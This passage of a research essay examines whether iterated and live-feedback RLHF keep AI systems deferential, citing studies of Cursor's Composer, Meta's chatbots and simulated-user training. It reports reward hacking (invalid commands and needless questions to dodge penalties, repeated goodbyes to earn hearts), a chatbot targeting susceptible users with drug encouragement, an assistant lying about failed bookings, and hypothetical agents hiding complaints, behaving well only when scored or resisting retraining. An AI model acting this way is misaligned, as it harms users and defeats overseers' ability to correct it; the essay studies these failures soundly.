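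In the first round, the gold score fell below zero after the policy moved about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, the score stayed above zero even at large distances for policies that had restarted from the supervised model. Training the reward model on all comparisons collected so far worked better than using only the newest ones or a fixed-size sample. The gains shrank after about three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained after four.

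The most reliable method was to restart each new policy from the supervised model while keeping all the judgments from earlier rounds. When training continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth round. Starting from a blend of earlier weights gave steady improvement but couldn't fix the worst runs.

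In this experiment, the gold model both labels the comparisons and defines success, so $j$ and $u$ are the same. The results are good evidence that repeated feedback and retraining bring the reward model closer to its judges, but they don't show what happens when the judges are wrong.

A reward model can also overfit to the mistakes of one policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites earlier work in which rewards learned during an agent's training failed to train a new agent from scratch. The paper's own repaired rewards mostly succeeded at this, but in a simulated glucose-monitoring task, performance deteriorated when the new agent trained for much longer than the agent used in the repair.

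Repeated rounds of feedback and retraining also need not converge. Suppose answers are best at 200 words, and a simple reward model can learn only whether longer or shorter is better near the current length, and how strongly. If the policy covers half the distance to 200 in each round, its answers go from 160 words to 180, 190 and 195. If it moves two and a half times the distance, they go from 160 to 260, 110 and 335. Every reward model in the second sequence favors the right direction, but the policy moves too far before new feedback is collected. More generally, Wolf and colleagues point out that a known guarantee of convergence requires small changes in the reward model to cause only small changes in what the policy writes, which reinforcement learning doesn't ensure.

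Retraining may even reinforce errors. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) point out that the policy generates the training data for the next reward model, but standard methods train the policy as if the reward model would not change. In a small simulation, a policy trained this way first approached the best behavior and then drifted away. This drift was particularly likely when the reward model was too small to represent what people wanted.

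Their remedy relies on predicting how a score will change. If the reward model takes one small training step on response $y$ to prompt $x$, with squared error as its loss, the change is roughly

$$r_{t+1}(x,y) - r_t(x,y) \approx -\eta\,\left(r_t(x,y) - U(x,y)\right)\,\lVert \nabla_\phi r_t(x,y) \rVert^2$$

Here $U$ is the true value, $\eta$ is the step size, and the last factor measures how easily the score moves. Retraining will lower an overrated response's score, so the method subtracts part of that drop in advance. Since nobody knows $U$, a practical version uses the previous change instead. If the last retraining lowered a response's score from 5 to 4, the method assumes the response is still overrated and, with a weight of 1, subtracts another point, treating it as a 3.

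On 817 questions that test truthfulness, an AI judge preferred the practical version to standard iterated RLHF 242 times to 201, with 374 ties. A version with direct access to the simulated judge won 63% of non-tied comparisons. The policy had only a billion parameters, and the team calls the experiment a proof of concept.

### How soon people have to update the objective

Between updates, the policy still optimizes a fixed reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports that such a model can remain easy to game even in long conversations. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies when optimizing a fixed objective does harm. In its mathematical model, a person wants more of several attributes of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs. A robot gets a proxy objective that includes only some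 of those attributes, and it keeps changing the world to raise that proxy.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and users' limited attention means that the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. With starting values chosen for illustration and a floor of zero for each attribute, the system might move through these states:

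| State | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Balanced | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Past the balance | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest proxy score | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the system trades a little diversity and well-being for much larger gains in revenue and engagement. Each further gain requires a larger loss, and beyond the balanced state the losses exceed the gains, but the proxy score keeps rising throughout.

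Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, an incomplete proxy eventually does this whatever attributes it mentions and however the robot optimizes it. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or bad for the person. Diminishing returns typically satisfy this condition. Second, some attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall low enough. The lower it can fall, the worse the eventual result, with no limit on how bad it can get.

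Updating the proxy can prevent the loss. Suppose people check the world at regular intervals and can replace the proxy or switch the robot off. They should choose the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, which is the extra value of a small increase divided by the extra resources it uses. In the example, an attribute at level $s$ has a sensitivity of $1/(2s)$. At the start, this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers' proxy is good. At the balanced state, all four sensitivities are 0.1. If the robot goes past that state, diversity and well-being have the higher sensitivity, and people should put them in the proxy instead.

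The proof that updates lead to improvement relies on several assumptions. The robot must be efficient, meaning that it takes resources from one attribute only to spend them on another. A wasteful robot might destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe response to the worst such robot is to switch it off immediately. People must also know which attributes currently matter most to them, and a person judging a confident but wrong tax answer does not know this.

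The robot must also change the world slowly relative to how often its proxy is updated. If the recommender reaches its highest proxy score before anyone checks, total value has already dropped from 16 to 14.1. Finally, the robot must not hinder people's attempts to change its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this key to their solution and refer to the off-switch game, but in their model the robot simply accepts each new proxy. The proof therefore assumes the kind of deference that iterated RLHF is supposed to supply.

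### Deference by the developers and by the policy

Together, the developers, judges and training runs resemble the robot in an assistance game. The growing collection of comparisons is a record of human behavior, retraining revises the estimate of what people want, and the next policy acts on the revised estimate. A company that works this way defers to its judges, but slowly and without tracking its uncertainty.

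In round $k$, training adjusts the policy to score well on that round's reward model, $r_k$. The next reward model, $r_{k+1}$, doesn't appear in the policy's objective, and people's new judgments reach the policy only when developers replace $r_k$. Designers of a standard-model machine could also replace its objective, but Russell worries that a capable machine pursuing the old objective has a reason to stop them. Iterated RLHF addresses this worry only if the policy doesn't prevent the next round.

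For example, suppose an agent runs a company's customer support for two months, and its reward is the number of tickets it closes. After the first month, the developers plan to review complaints and retrain it to close only the tickets it has solved. Retraining would reduce the number of tickets it closes in the second month from 100 to 70. Under its current reward, the agent therefore does better by hiding the complaints if hiding them takes less effort than closing 30 tickets. A robot in an assistance game would treat the complaints as evidence that people wanted something other than closed tickets, and would lower its estimate of the value of closing those 30 tickets.

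Textbook RLHF creates no such incentive, because it scores one response at a time and nothing a response does to later training can raise its score. Training therefore gives the policy no reason to resist the next round, or to welcome it. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) describes research on off switches and correctable agents as an effort to make agents value changes to their reward functions as people do, or at least be indifferent to them. Scoring single responses partly achieves this indifference, but not when developers reward an agent for the outcome of a long task that continues through an update. It also constrains only what training rewards, not what goals a trained policy might have.

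In the full theory of Gauthier and colleagues, a policy that takes retraining into account discounts overrated responses because it anticipates the correction. But the same calculation gives extra credit to responses that push the next reward model toward higher scores. Their analysis suggests that taking retraining into account can work better than ignoring it, but the policy still aims for a high score from a reward model it can influence, which isn't the same as deferring.

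In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, written soon after ChatGPT came out, Christiano argues that the simplest plausible strategies for alignment have people, perhaps with help from other AI systems, rate a model's actions by how much they expect to like the consequences. Developers then train the model to take highly rated actions. Nobody has to write down human values or define deference. People can give a low rating when they see an agent hiding complaints and a high rating when it accepts a correction, so Christiano's defense of RLHF doesn't depend on the policy welcoming correction for the right reasons.

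He also says this could fail because consequences are hard to evaluate and some outputs look fine but are bad. A model might also behave well until it has a chance to do serious harm, then act too quickly for anyone to detect or correct it. He considers it very unclear whether these problems become fatal before or after AI has transformed society, including alignment research. He says nearly all the arguments for failure apply above human ability but don't establish how far above.

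In the meantime, he thinks researchers learn more from building RLHF and studying its failures than from predicting them. For instance, they can train a model using weak judges and have stronger ones check the results. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, also involve training on expensive human evaluations, so work on RLHF carries over to them.

This is a strong case for developing RLHF and improving the evaluations, but only a partial answer to Russell. If judges can foresee what an action will do, a policy trained on their ratings may be safe whether or not it is uncertain about what people want. Russell's proposal is meant for situations where judges can't foresee this. In those situations, the policy has reason to ask first only if the judges also rewarded it for asking.

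Whether the next round comes in time then depends on how visible the damage is, how fast it grows and whether anyone can undo it. Suppose an agent handles a million tasks a week and makes a serious mistake in one of every 10,000. If the reward model is updated weekly, the agent makes about 100 such mistakes between updates. Judges who check 2,000 tasks at random have only an 18% chance of seeing any of them. If the mistakes are wrong refunds, the company can correct them once somebody notices. If the agent has deleted the only copies of customers' records, retraining can't bring them back. Requiring the agent to get permission before each deletion would protect the records even if the reward model were wrong, provided that the agent complied and the person answering knew what was at stake. But that safeguard relies on people's judgments at run time, as Russell wanted.

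## Does learning from live user feedback restore deference?

Instead of waiting for hired judges, some developers release a model, record how users react to it, and adjust its weights within hours. Of all the ways to train on human feedback, this comes closest to Russell's proposal, because the system keeps receiving information about what people want while it is in use.

### Cursor's coding models

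Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in language model, Tab, that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025 the company released a version trained on which suggestions users accepted and rejected. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours in which Cursor sends a new version to users, collects their reactions and trains on them. The new Tab makes 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate.

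In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, a suggestion earns on average

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. Users' reactions teach the model what $p$ is, but they have no effect on the 25%, which the developers chose. Suppose a bad suggestion annoys one programmer as much as a good one helps. The right threshold for that person is 50%, and no number of rejections will move it there. In an assistance game, the cost of an interruption would be part of $\theta$, and turning suggestions off for an afternoon would be evidence about it.

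In March 2026, Cursor described a similar method for Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company can release an improved version as often as every five hours, after testing it for regressions. In a live comparison, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

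Composer also learned to exploit loopholes in its training. Cursor at first discarded any training example in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, avoiding the negative reward. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. It edited less and less until staff noticed and changed the reward function.

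Composer's training favored those questions, which looked like deference, because they avoided a penalty. In the off-switch game, by contrast, a robot waits for a person because the person's decision could lead to a better outcome. Although users kept reacting and the weights changed every few hours, the problem lasted until someone at Cursor rewrote the rule that turned reactions into reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that fooling real users is harder than gaming a benchmark, and that each loophole the model exploits shows developers what to fix. They say that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. This condition is often close to true for code, because a programmer can run the program and see whether it works. It is less plausible when the code has a security hole that nobody finds until much later.

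### Reactions as evidence and as a target

Suppose an assistant plans trips, and 60% of its itineraries work. Users give a thumbs-up if the trip goes well and a thumbs-down if it doesn't. Training could improve the planning, so that 70% of itineraries work. Or it could teach the assistant to add a reassuring message that persuades half the users with bad itineraries that they were just unlucky.

| | Itineraries that work | Thumbs-up | Chance that an itinerary with a thumbs-up worked |
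|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| Better planning | 70% | 70% | 100% |
| Reassurance | 60% | 80% | 75% |

If a system is trained to get more thumbs-ups, reassuring the user raises the thumbs-up rate by 10 percentage points more than planning better does. A reaction depends on both the work and the person judging it, so training for good reactions rewards the system for changing whichever is easier. The system doesn't need to intend this, because training strengthens whatever behavior came before a thumbs-up.

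An agent that uses reactions as evidence, and accounts for how its reassurance affects them, has no such reason. It reads a thumbs-up as a 75% chance that the itinerary worked and a thumbs-down as a sign that it failed. Its average estimate is $0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.6$, the same as without the message. The agent therefore gains nothing from reassuring the user, and it can no longer tell which trips went wrong.

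Meta used one signal both as evidence and as a training objective. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of the company's chatbot would react to a message with a heart, which happens about once in a thousand messages. The model's scores were strong evidence of how users would react. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained to earn hearts, the average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how often users gave them.

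The team then made predicted hearts part of the training reward, alongside helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more hearts, or about 28 extra per 100,000 messages, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and the chatbot learned to end conversations, with the share of its messages containing "bye" rising from 0.72% to 2.8%. It sometimes said goodbye several times in a row to someone who was still typing. With a third as much weight on hearts, hearts rose 9.7% and the team saw no repeated goodbyes.

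OpenAI had similar trouble in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions.

Another Meta team was more cautious about live signals but still aimed for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team found users' reactions noisy even after heavy filtering, so they based the main reward on trained annotators' preferences. They used predictions of whether a user would reply or give a thumbs-up only to help select training examples. They judged each public release by a week-long test of engagement, in which a person chatting for longer than they would like counts as a success. Seven of the eight releases raised engagement.

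### Finding the users who can be influenced

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest version of the model and trained it toward the best-rated ones and away from the worst.

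The experiments used four settings in which a harmful response could earn a better rating. In one, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something destructive, such as taking drugs again, and gave good ratings if it encouraged them. In another, users asked for a booking, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. The third involved advice on trying something harmful, and the fourth involved questions about politics.

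Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use and violence. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had gone through, or tried to talk users out of the trip. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

Most people would not reward a chatbot for telling them to take drugs, so the team made only some of the therapy users susceptible and gave each user a short background that hinted at whether they were. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage them to take drugs while giving the others sensible advice.

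Keeping the share of susceptible users small offers little protection, because the chatbot can treat them differently from everyone else. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and they approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of sensible advice 30% of the time. Encouraging only them raises overall approval by $0.02 \times 60 = 1.2$ percentage points without changing approval among everyone else. A developer looking at the average would see a slight improvement. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the chatbot and the original model.

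Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in standard safety data did little for the therapy chatbot, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data, though it did improve scores on the standard tests. They also had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the assistant switched from lying about bookings to steering users away from making them, a subtler problem that the filter was less likely to catch.

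Williams and colleagues simulated all the users and wrote the instructions that made some of them susceptible. They concede that the harmful-advice setting was unrealistic, because users who followed the bad advice went on to have a good experience. The results therefore show what training does if such users exist, not how common they are. Williams and colleagues point out that hired judges are harder to exploit individually, because the model usually knows nothing about who will rate its answer. Live feedback removes that protection, because the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer.

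### Rigging the learning process

Developers could instead have an agent learn a reward function from people's reactions and maximize it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) show in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* that this can also give the agent a reason to influence people if it learns while it acts.

They describe a learning process by the probability it gives each reward function $R$ after a complete history $h$ of actions and observations. If the agent follows policy $\pi$, the reward function it can expect to learn is

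$$\bar{R}_\pi = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\, R$$

The process is *unriggable* if this average is the same for every policy, from any point in the history onward. It is *riggable* if the agent can change the average by acting differently. A stricter condition is that the process is *uninfluenceable*, which means that facts about the environment $\mu$ settle how likely each reward function is, and the agent's history only provides evidence about those facts:

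$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

In their example, a child asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the first answer. Banking is worth 10 points to a child who wants to be a banker, and medicine is worth 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor. If the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the learning process is riggable, and the child does best by asking the mother. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals their shared opinion. If each parent's answer is an independent coin flip, the process is unriggable, because the average outcome is the same whichever parent the child asks, but the child's choice of parent still decides the career when the parents disagree.

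A riggable process can give an agent a reason not to ask at all. In a small grid-world experiment, both parents would say "doctor" and the agent could predict this, but until it asked, it gave each career a 50% chance of being right. It therefore went straight for the banker's money, which it valued at 4.9 points, because asking first would have left it with at most 0.7. Judged by the career its parents actually favored, it scored −0.1.

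Armstrong and colleagues suggest basing the reward on what people would have said if the agent had not acted. They compare this to telling an agent to maximize the reward that someone would have written in an envelope an hour from now if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but doing so gives it no information about what the person would have written. The method requires designers to define terms like "asking" and "parent" in advance. The team also warns that a process people can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable, which is a problem for anyone who wants a machine to keep accepting corrections.

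An assistance game seems to escape the problem, because $\theta$ is settled before the robot acts and people's behavior only reveals it. In an internet forum debate with Stuart Armstrong, Rohin Shah traced the danger to two-module designs in which the acting module is smarter than the one that estimates what a person wants. If the acting module can predict that a person who has been given heroin will ask for more, it can give them heroin so that the other module infers they love it. In an assistance game, one agent both predicts the request and interprets it, so its action can't push its average estimate in a chosen direction, just as the trip planner's estimate stayed at 60%. Shah granted that such an agent could still misread a craving as a preference, but it wouldn't cause the craving in order to change its own estimate.

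Armstrong replied that the agent could reach the same result without tricking itself. Suppose someone would refuse heroin if asked first, but would beg for more after being forced to take it. Both facts fit a reward function on which heroin is bad for this person if the agent asks first and good if it doesn't. An agent that accepts this function has a reason not to ask. In *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, Armstrong gives a more formal version, in which a robot's first action can change what a human will pursue from then on, so that the robot in practice chooses the human's goal while in theory only updating its beliefs about $\theta$.

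Armstrong and Shah narrowed their disagreement. Armstrong accepted that an agent can't rig the learning process if its beliefs are about something it can't influence, but noted that a process can seem to meet this condition when it doesn't. For example, an agent that starts with even odds on two rewards and updates on whatever its programmer says can still manipulate the programmer. Shah agreed that assistance games don't come close to handling people who acquire new preferences.

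### When the AI changes what people want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024), which Russell co-authored, models a person's reward parameters $\theta$ as changing over time, partly in response to what the AI does. Its transition rule gives the probability of the next state of the world and of the person's next $\theta$. The same event can be good by one $\theta$ and bad by another, so designers have to decide which $\theta$ to judge it by.

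In their main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob or do nothing. Bob doesn't want to see them and values the first one at −100 points. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further one at 100. Over three steps the total is $-100 + 100 + 100 = 100$, so an AI that adds up Bob's reactions as they come will convert him. Other ways of scoring give different results:

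| Whose judgment counts | Existing method it resembles | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | Recommender systems trained on clicks | Converts him if it plans at least three steps ahead |
| Bob as he was at the start | Learning a reward model once, then optimizing it | Leaves him alone, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, keeps him one |
| Bob as he is at the end | RLHF in which judges rate finished responses | Converts him even if it plans only one step ahead |
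| Every version of Bob that could exist | None in common use | Does nothing |

The last row is the team's own proposal, which lets the AI influence a person only if every version of that person would find the result at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. This would allow some teaching, for example, but it allows no influence when the versions disagree as much as Bob's do. The team compared eight objectives and concluded that each one either permits influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be much use.

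Shorter planning doesn't solve the problem either. An AI that looks only one or two steps ahead has no reason to convert Bob in the first row. But clickbait brings reward immediately and loses users' trust only later, so a system that plans further ahead has more reason to avoid it.

New feedback may not undo the influence. If developers retrain the system after Bob's conversion and ask him what he wants, he will ask for more conspiracy theories. His answer correctly reports his present preferences, so the system can record it accurately and still serve a goal that it gave him.

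These results also count against relying on uncertainty alone. Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows every version of the person's preferences and how they change. It still has to favor one version over another, and it can't work out which by learning more about the person.

### When a reaction counts as deference

A programmer can veto a suggestion from Tab by ignoring it, because the editor waits for a keypress before inserting it, whatever the model has learned. Training on the rejection changes later suggestions for all users, and may improve them, but it doesn't give the programmer any more control over this edit.

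Whether the training is deferential depends on how it counts approval that the system produced by influencing someone. Suppose a traveler gives a bad itinerary a thumbs-up because the assistant talked them out of complaining. If that thumbs-up earns full reward, the system has a fixed goal of approval, even if its weights change every five hours. If the system discounts the thumbs-up because of how it was obtained, it is using the reaction as evidence of what the traveler wanted. This works when what people want is fairly stable, as with code that has to run. When the system can change what people want, someone has to decide which changes are acceptable, and users' reactions can't settle that question.

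At Cursor and Meta, people, not the models, discounted the feedback. Cursor's staff saw that Composer's questions were a way around the reward and rewrote the reward, and Meta's researchers recognized the goodbyes as a trick. Frequent updates leave people less time to catch such problems. If staff take a week to notice a loophole, a company that updates its model every five hours will have released about 33 versions that could exploit it.

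## Does a model trained by RLHF pursue the reward model's score once deployed?

Russell's warning is about machines that optimize an objective while they act, but in RLHF the model is optimized against the reward model only during training. Developers usually stop running the reward model once the trained model is deployed. The reward model helped shape the deployed model's weights, but the training objective alone doesn't determine what the deployed model is trying to do, or whether it is trying to do anything.

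Best-of-$n$ sampling is an exception. If a company has its chatbot draft 16 replies to each message and sends the one with the highest score, the system as a whole maximizes the frozen reward at run time, even if the chatbot itself does not.

### What a reward does to a policy

PPO is a refinement of a simpler method called the policy gradient. If $w$ stands for the policy's weights, training moves them in the direction

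$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_w}\left[\left(r(x,y) - b\right)\nabla_w \ln \pi_w(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $b$ is a baseline, such as the average score for the prompt, and $\nabla_w \ln \pi_w(y \mid x)$ is the change in the weights that would make response $y$ more likely. Suppose a policy is asked to comment on a poem. Half of its comments are blunt and score 1, and half are gentle and score 3. With a baseline of 2, the multiplier is −1 for blunt comments and 1 for gentle ones, so the update makes gentle comments more likely.

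Training uses the 3 only to set the direction and size of a change in the policy's weights, and the policy never receives it as an input. The updated weights might produce a habit of gentle phrasing, some concern for the poet's feelings, or a guess at what a judge would like, and any of these would have earned the 3.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022) argues that reinforcement learning is unlikely to produce reward optimizers, which he defines as agents that reliably prefer getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The robot's computations at those moments are about trash, so training strengthens those computations. If the robot later finds out about the button, it can predict that pressing it would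 train it to press buttons instead of collecting trash. A robot that cares about trash therefore has a reason not to press the button.

In reply to the objection that training selects for policies that get a lot of reward, Turner argues that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors reaching red objects as much as getting reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes but didn't produce people who care about that above everything else.

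Some learning algorithms provably converge on the policy with the highest possible reward, but the proofs assume that the agent explores every option. Turner points out that if the proofs applied to people, anyone's learning algorithm could force them to travel across the world to take cocaine. Language models explore narrowly too, and training can reinforce only the responses they produce. If a policy would give some very high-scoring response once in a billion attempts, a training run with a million samples has a 0.1% chance of producing it.

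### Whether seeking the score wins in training

Paul Christiano replied to Turner's essay that policies learned by reinforcement learning probably aren't pure optimizers of anything. But he expected training to eventually favor systems that choose the actions they expect to lead to reward, because once a system understands the world well, this will outperform trying to complete the task. In the same discussion, Lukas Finnveden applied this to RLHF, arguing that if a model can almost always do slightly better by working out which action a person will rate highest, training keeps pushing it to do so.

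Suppose labelers judge 1,000 pairs of answers, choosing the better answer 900 times and the more flattering one 100 times. A policy that always gives the better answer matches their choices 900 times, while one that predicts the labelers matches all 1,000. But a policy could also match all 1,000 without any concept of a labeler or a score, by giving the better answer except on a few topics where it has picked up a habit of flattery. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls such combinations "kludges" and counts them among the kinds of motivation that could do as well as possible in training.

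Steve Byrnes defended a weaker version of Turner's claim, that an agent won't *necessarily* try to maximize reward. Early in training, completing the task and getting the reward may nearly always coincide, so an agent could come to want either, or both. If it comes to want the task done and understands its situation well enough, it may avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Other features of training, such as regularization, which penalizes some kinds of network, can also favor a policy with slightly lower reward.

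Christiano doubted that limited exploration could preserve a goal of completing the task unless reward matched the task perfectly in practice. A learned reward model is unlikely to meet that condition because its errors are spread over many kinds of prompt. His objection is therefore stronger against RLHF than against the trash robot. It shows that training favors policies adapted to the reward model's errors, but a set of learned habits can produce that adaptation just as well as a general desire for a high score.

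Other critics think Turner's claim holds for too few algorithms. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question, cites the writer gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods, such as PPO, that don't plan with a model of the world. The narrower claim still covers InstructGPT, but not systems that search for high-reward actions as they run.

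Turner has also withdrawn one part of the argument. The trash robot learns about trash long before it learns about rewards, but a language model has read a great deal about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. Training could therefore strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce them spontaneously.

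If training did produce a policy that cares only about its score, it isn't obvious what it would do in a deployment with no score. Redwood Research thinks this is genuinely ambiguous, but that such a policy might well act as though it were still in training. Suppose it gives probability $q$ to the possibility that its current actions will get a score, and action $a$ would score $s(a)$. Its expected score is

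$$q\,s(a) + (1-q)\times 0$$

The same action is best for any $q$ above zero. A policy that isn't sure it has left training could therefore keep maximizing the reward model's score even when nobody is running the reward model.

A policy with mixed motives would behave less consistently. Suppose checking a customer's records would raise its score by 10 points, but skipping the check is worth 1 point to it for some other reason. It will do the check only if $q$, the probability it assigns to being scored, is above 10%. Developers would see careful work in every test that the policy believed was training, and would discover the other motive only after the policy became confident that nobody was scoring it.

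### Many programs fit the same training data

Rohin Shah makes a more general argument that doesn't depend on whether policies seek reward. He describes deep learning as a search over programs for one that performs well on the training objective. The intelligence is in the program that the search finds, not in the search. The learned program itself would have to keep track of its uncertainty about what people want, and reduce it by observing them, to be safe in the way an assistance game is meant to be. But training only constrains what the program does on the training inputs, and many programs do the same thing on those inputs, including some that don't reason about what people want.

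For example, suppose a company trains an agent to tidy shared folders, and users sometimes tell it to stop. The agent always stops in training. Here are four programs that would do this, and what they might do later:

| What the program does | In training, a user says "stop" | A user says "stop", but the agent is sure nobody will check | The user hasn't noticed that the cleanup will delete a file they need |
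|---|---|---|---|
| Works out what the user wants | Stops | Stops | Mentions the file |
| Obeys explicit commands | Stops | Stops | Deletes the file |
| Seeks a high score | Stops | May carry on | Mentions the file if it expects this to score well |
| Finishes the cleanup unless somebody would catch it disobeying | Stops | Carries on | Deletes the file |

Training on cases like those in the last column would help separate the programs. Cases in the third column are harder to train on, because every response that affects training gets a score, so somebody or something checks it. Developers can only create situations where the agent *believes* nobody will check, and a capable agent may not believe it.

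Training against a frozen reward model can therefore produce a policy that infers people's wishes from the conversation and accepts correction. Such a policy can score well, as the earlier objection about prompts showed, and Shah's argument does not rule out training that produces one. But training can also produce a policy with a goal that nobody chose, and this goal may be fixed in the way Russell feared.

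In Turner's example, the robot leaves the reward button alone because pressing it would make it care less about trash. By the same logic, it has a reason to avoid any retraining that would have that effect. In a footnote to Turner's essay, Quintin Pope remarks that an AI would probably want control over the button, if only to prevent changes to its values that it wouldn't endorse. Pope calls this power-seeking, as distinct from reward-seeking. If Turner is right, the reward model's score may not be the deployed system's objective, but another objective could take its place, and developers could not inspect it as they can a reward model.

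Shah thinks highly of assistance games as a framework, but this argument is his main reason for not working on them. He would be more enthusiastic if capable AI seemed likely to come from explicit planning or search, where designers can decide what the system reasons about. AssistanceZero, a Minecraft assistant that explicitly predicts the player's goal, is closer to that kind of system than a chatbot is.

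### Whether trained models ask what people want

If RLHF produces policies that try to find out what people want, they should ask when a request is unclear, but early chatbots seldom did. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took human conversations about teaching, emotional support and persuasion, and had language models write one speaker's next message. They counted "grounding acts", which people use to establish that they understand each other, such as asking for clarification, asking a follow-up question or acknowledging what somebody said. The models' messages were 77.5% less likely than the humans' to contain one. They also found that training on preference data of the time made grounding acts rarer.

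That result describes models from 2023, but the problem persisted after them. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) analyzed logs of real conversations and found that language models were three times less likely than people to start a clarification and 16 times less likely to make a follow-up request.

A likely reason is that labelers rate a clarifying question without seeing what the user's reply would make possible. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2025) took ambiguous questions to which different people expected different answers. They labeled each clarifying question by simulating each person's reply and the model's next answer, then checking whether each person got the answer they wanted. Models trained on these labels did 5% better at recovering the different expected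 answers than models trained on ordinary labels. The method also made models 3% more accurate at deciding whether to ask a clarifying question.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to whole conversations about writing documents, coding and mathematics. A language model played a user with a goal $g$, which the policy couldn't see. To score a response $y$ to the conversation so far, $x$, the team simulated possible continuations $f$ and averaged the results:

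$$\mathbb{E}_{f}\left[R(x, y, f;\, g)\right]$$

The reward $R$ added success at the user's task to a language model's rating of how well the policy collaborated, then subtracted a penalty for long conversations. A question could therefore raise the reward by leading to a better document, while a pointless one lowered it by wasting the user's time.

Compared with the baselines, the trained models did 18.5% better on the tasks on average, and judges rated their interactivity 46.3% higher. In a study with 201 people, satisfaction rose by 17.6% and the time people spent fell by 10.4%. On a separate test, the policy asked for clarification on about half of the ambiguous questions, up from roughly one in six before training. It also asked more often than before when the question was already clear.

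These experiments are the best evidence that a policy can respond to people's wishes even when its reward function is frozen. CollabLLM's reward function never changed, yet the policy learned to find out what a user wanted and act on the answer. But it learned this from a simulated user whose goal was set in advance, whereas real users may have no settled goal or may change their goal because of what the model writes.

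Asking questions is also weak evidence of deference by itself, since Cursor's Composer learned to ask them to avoid a penalty. A policy that asks in order to learn should ask more often when a request is ambiguous, and its later work should depend on the answer.

### Whether trained models pursue scores

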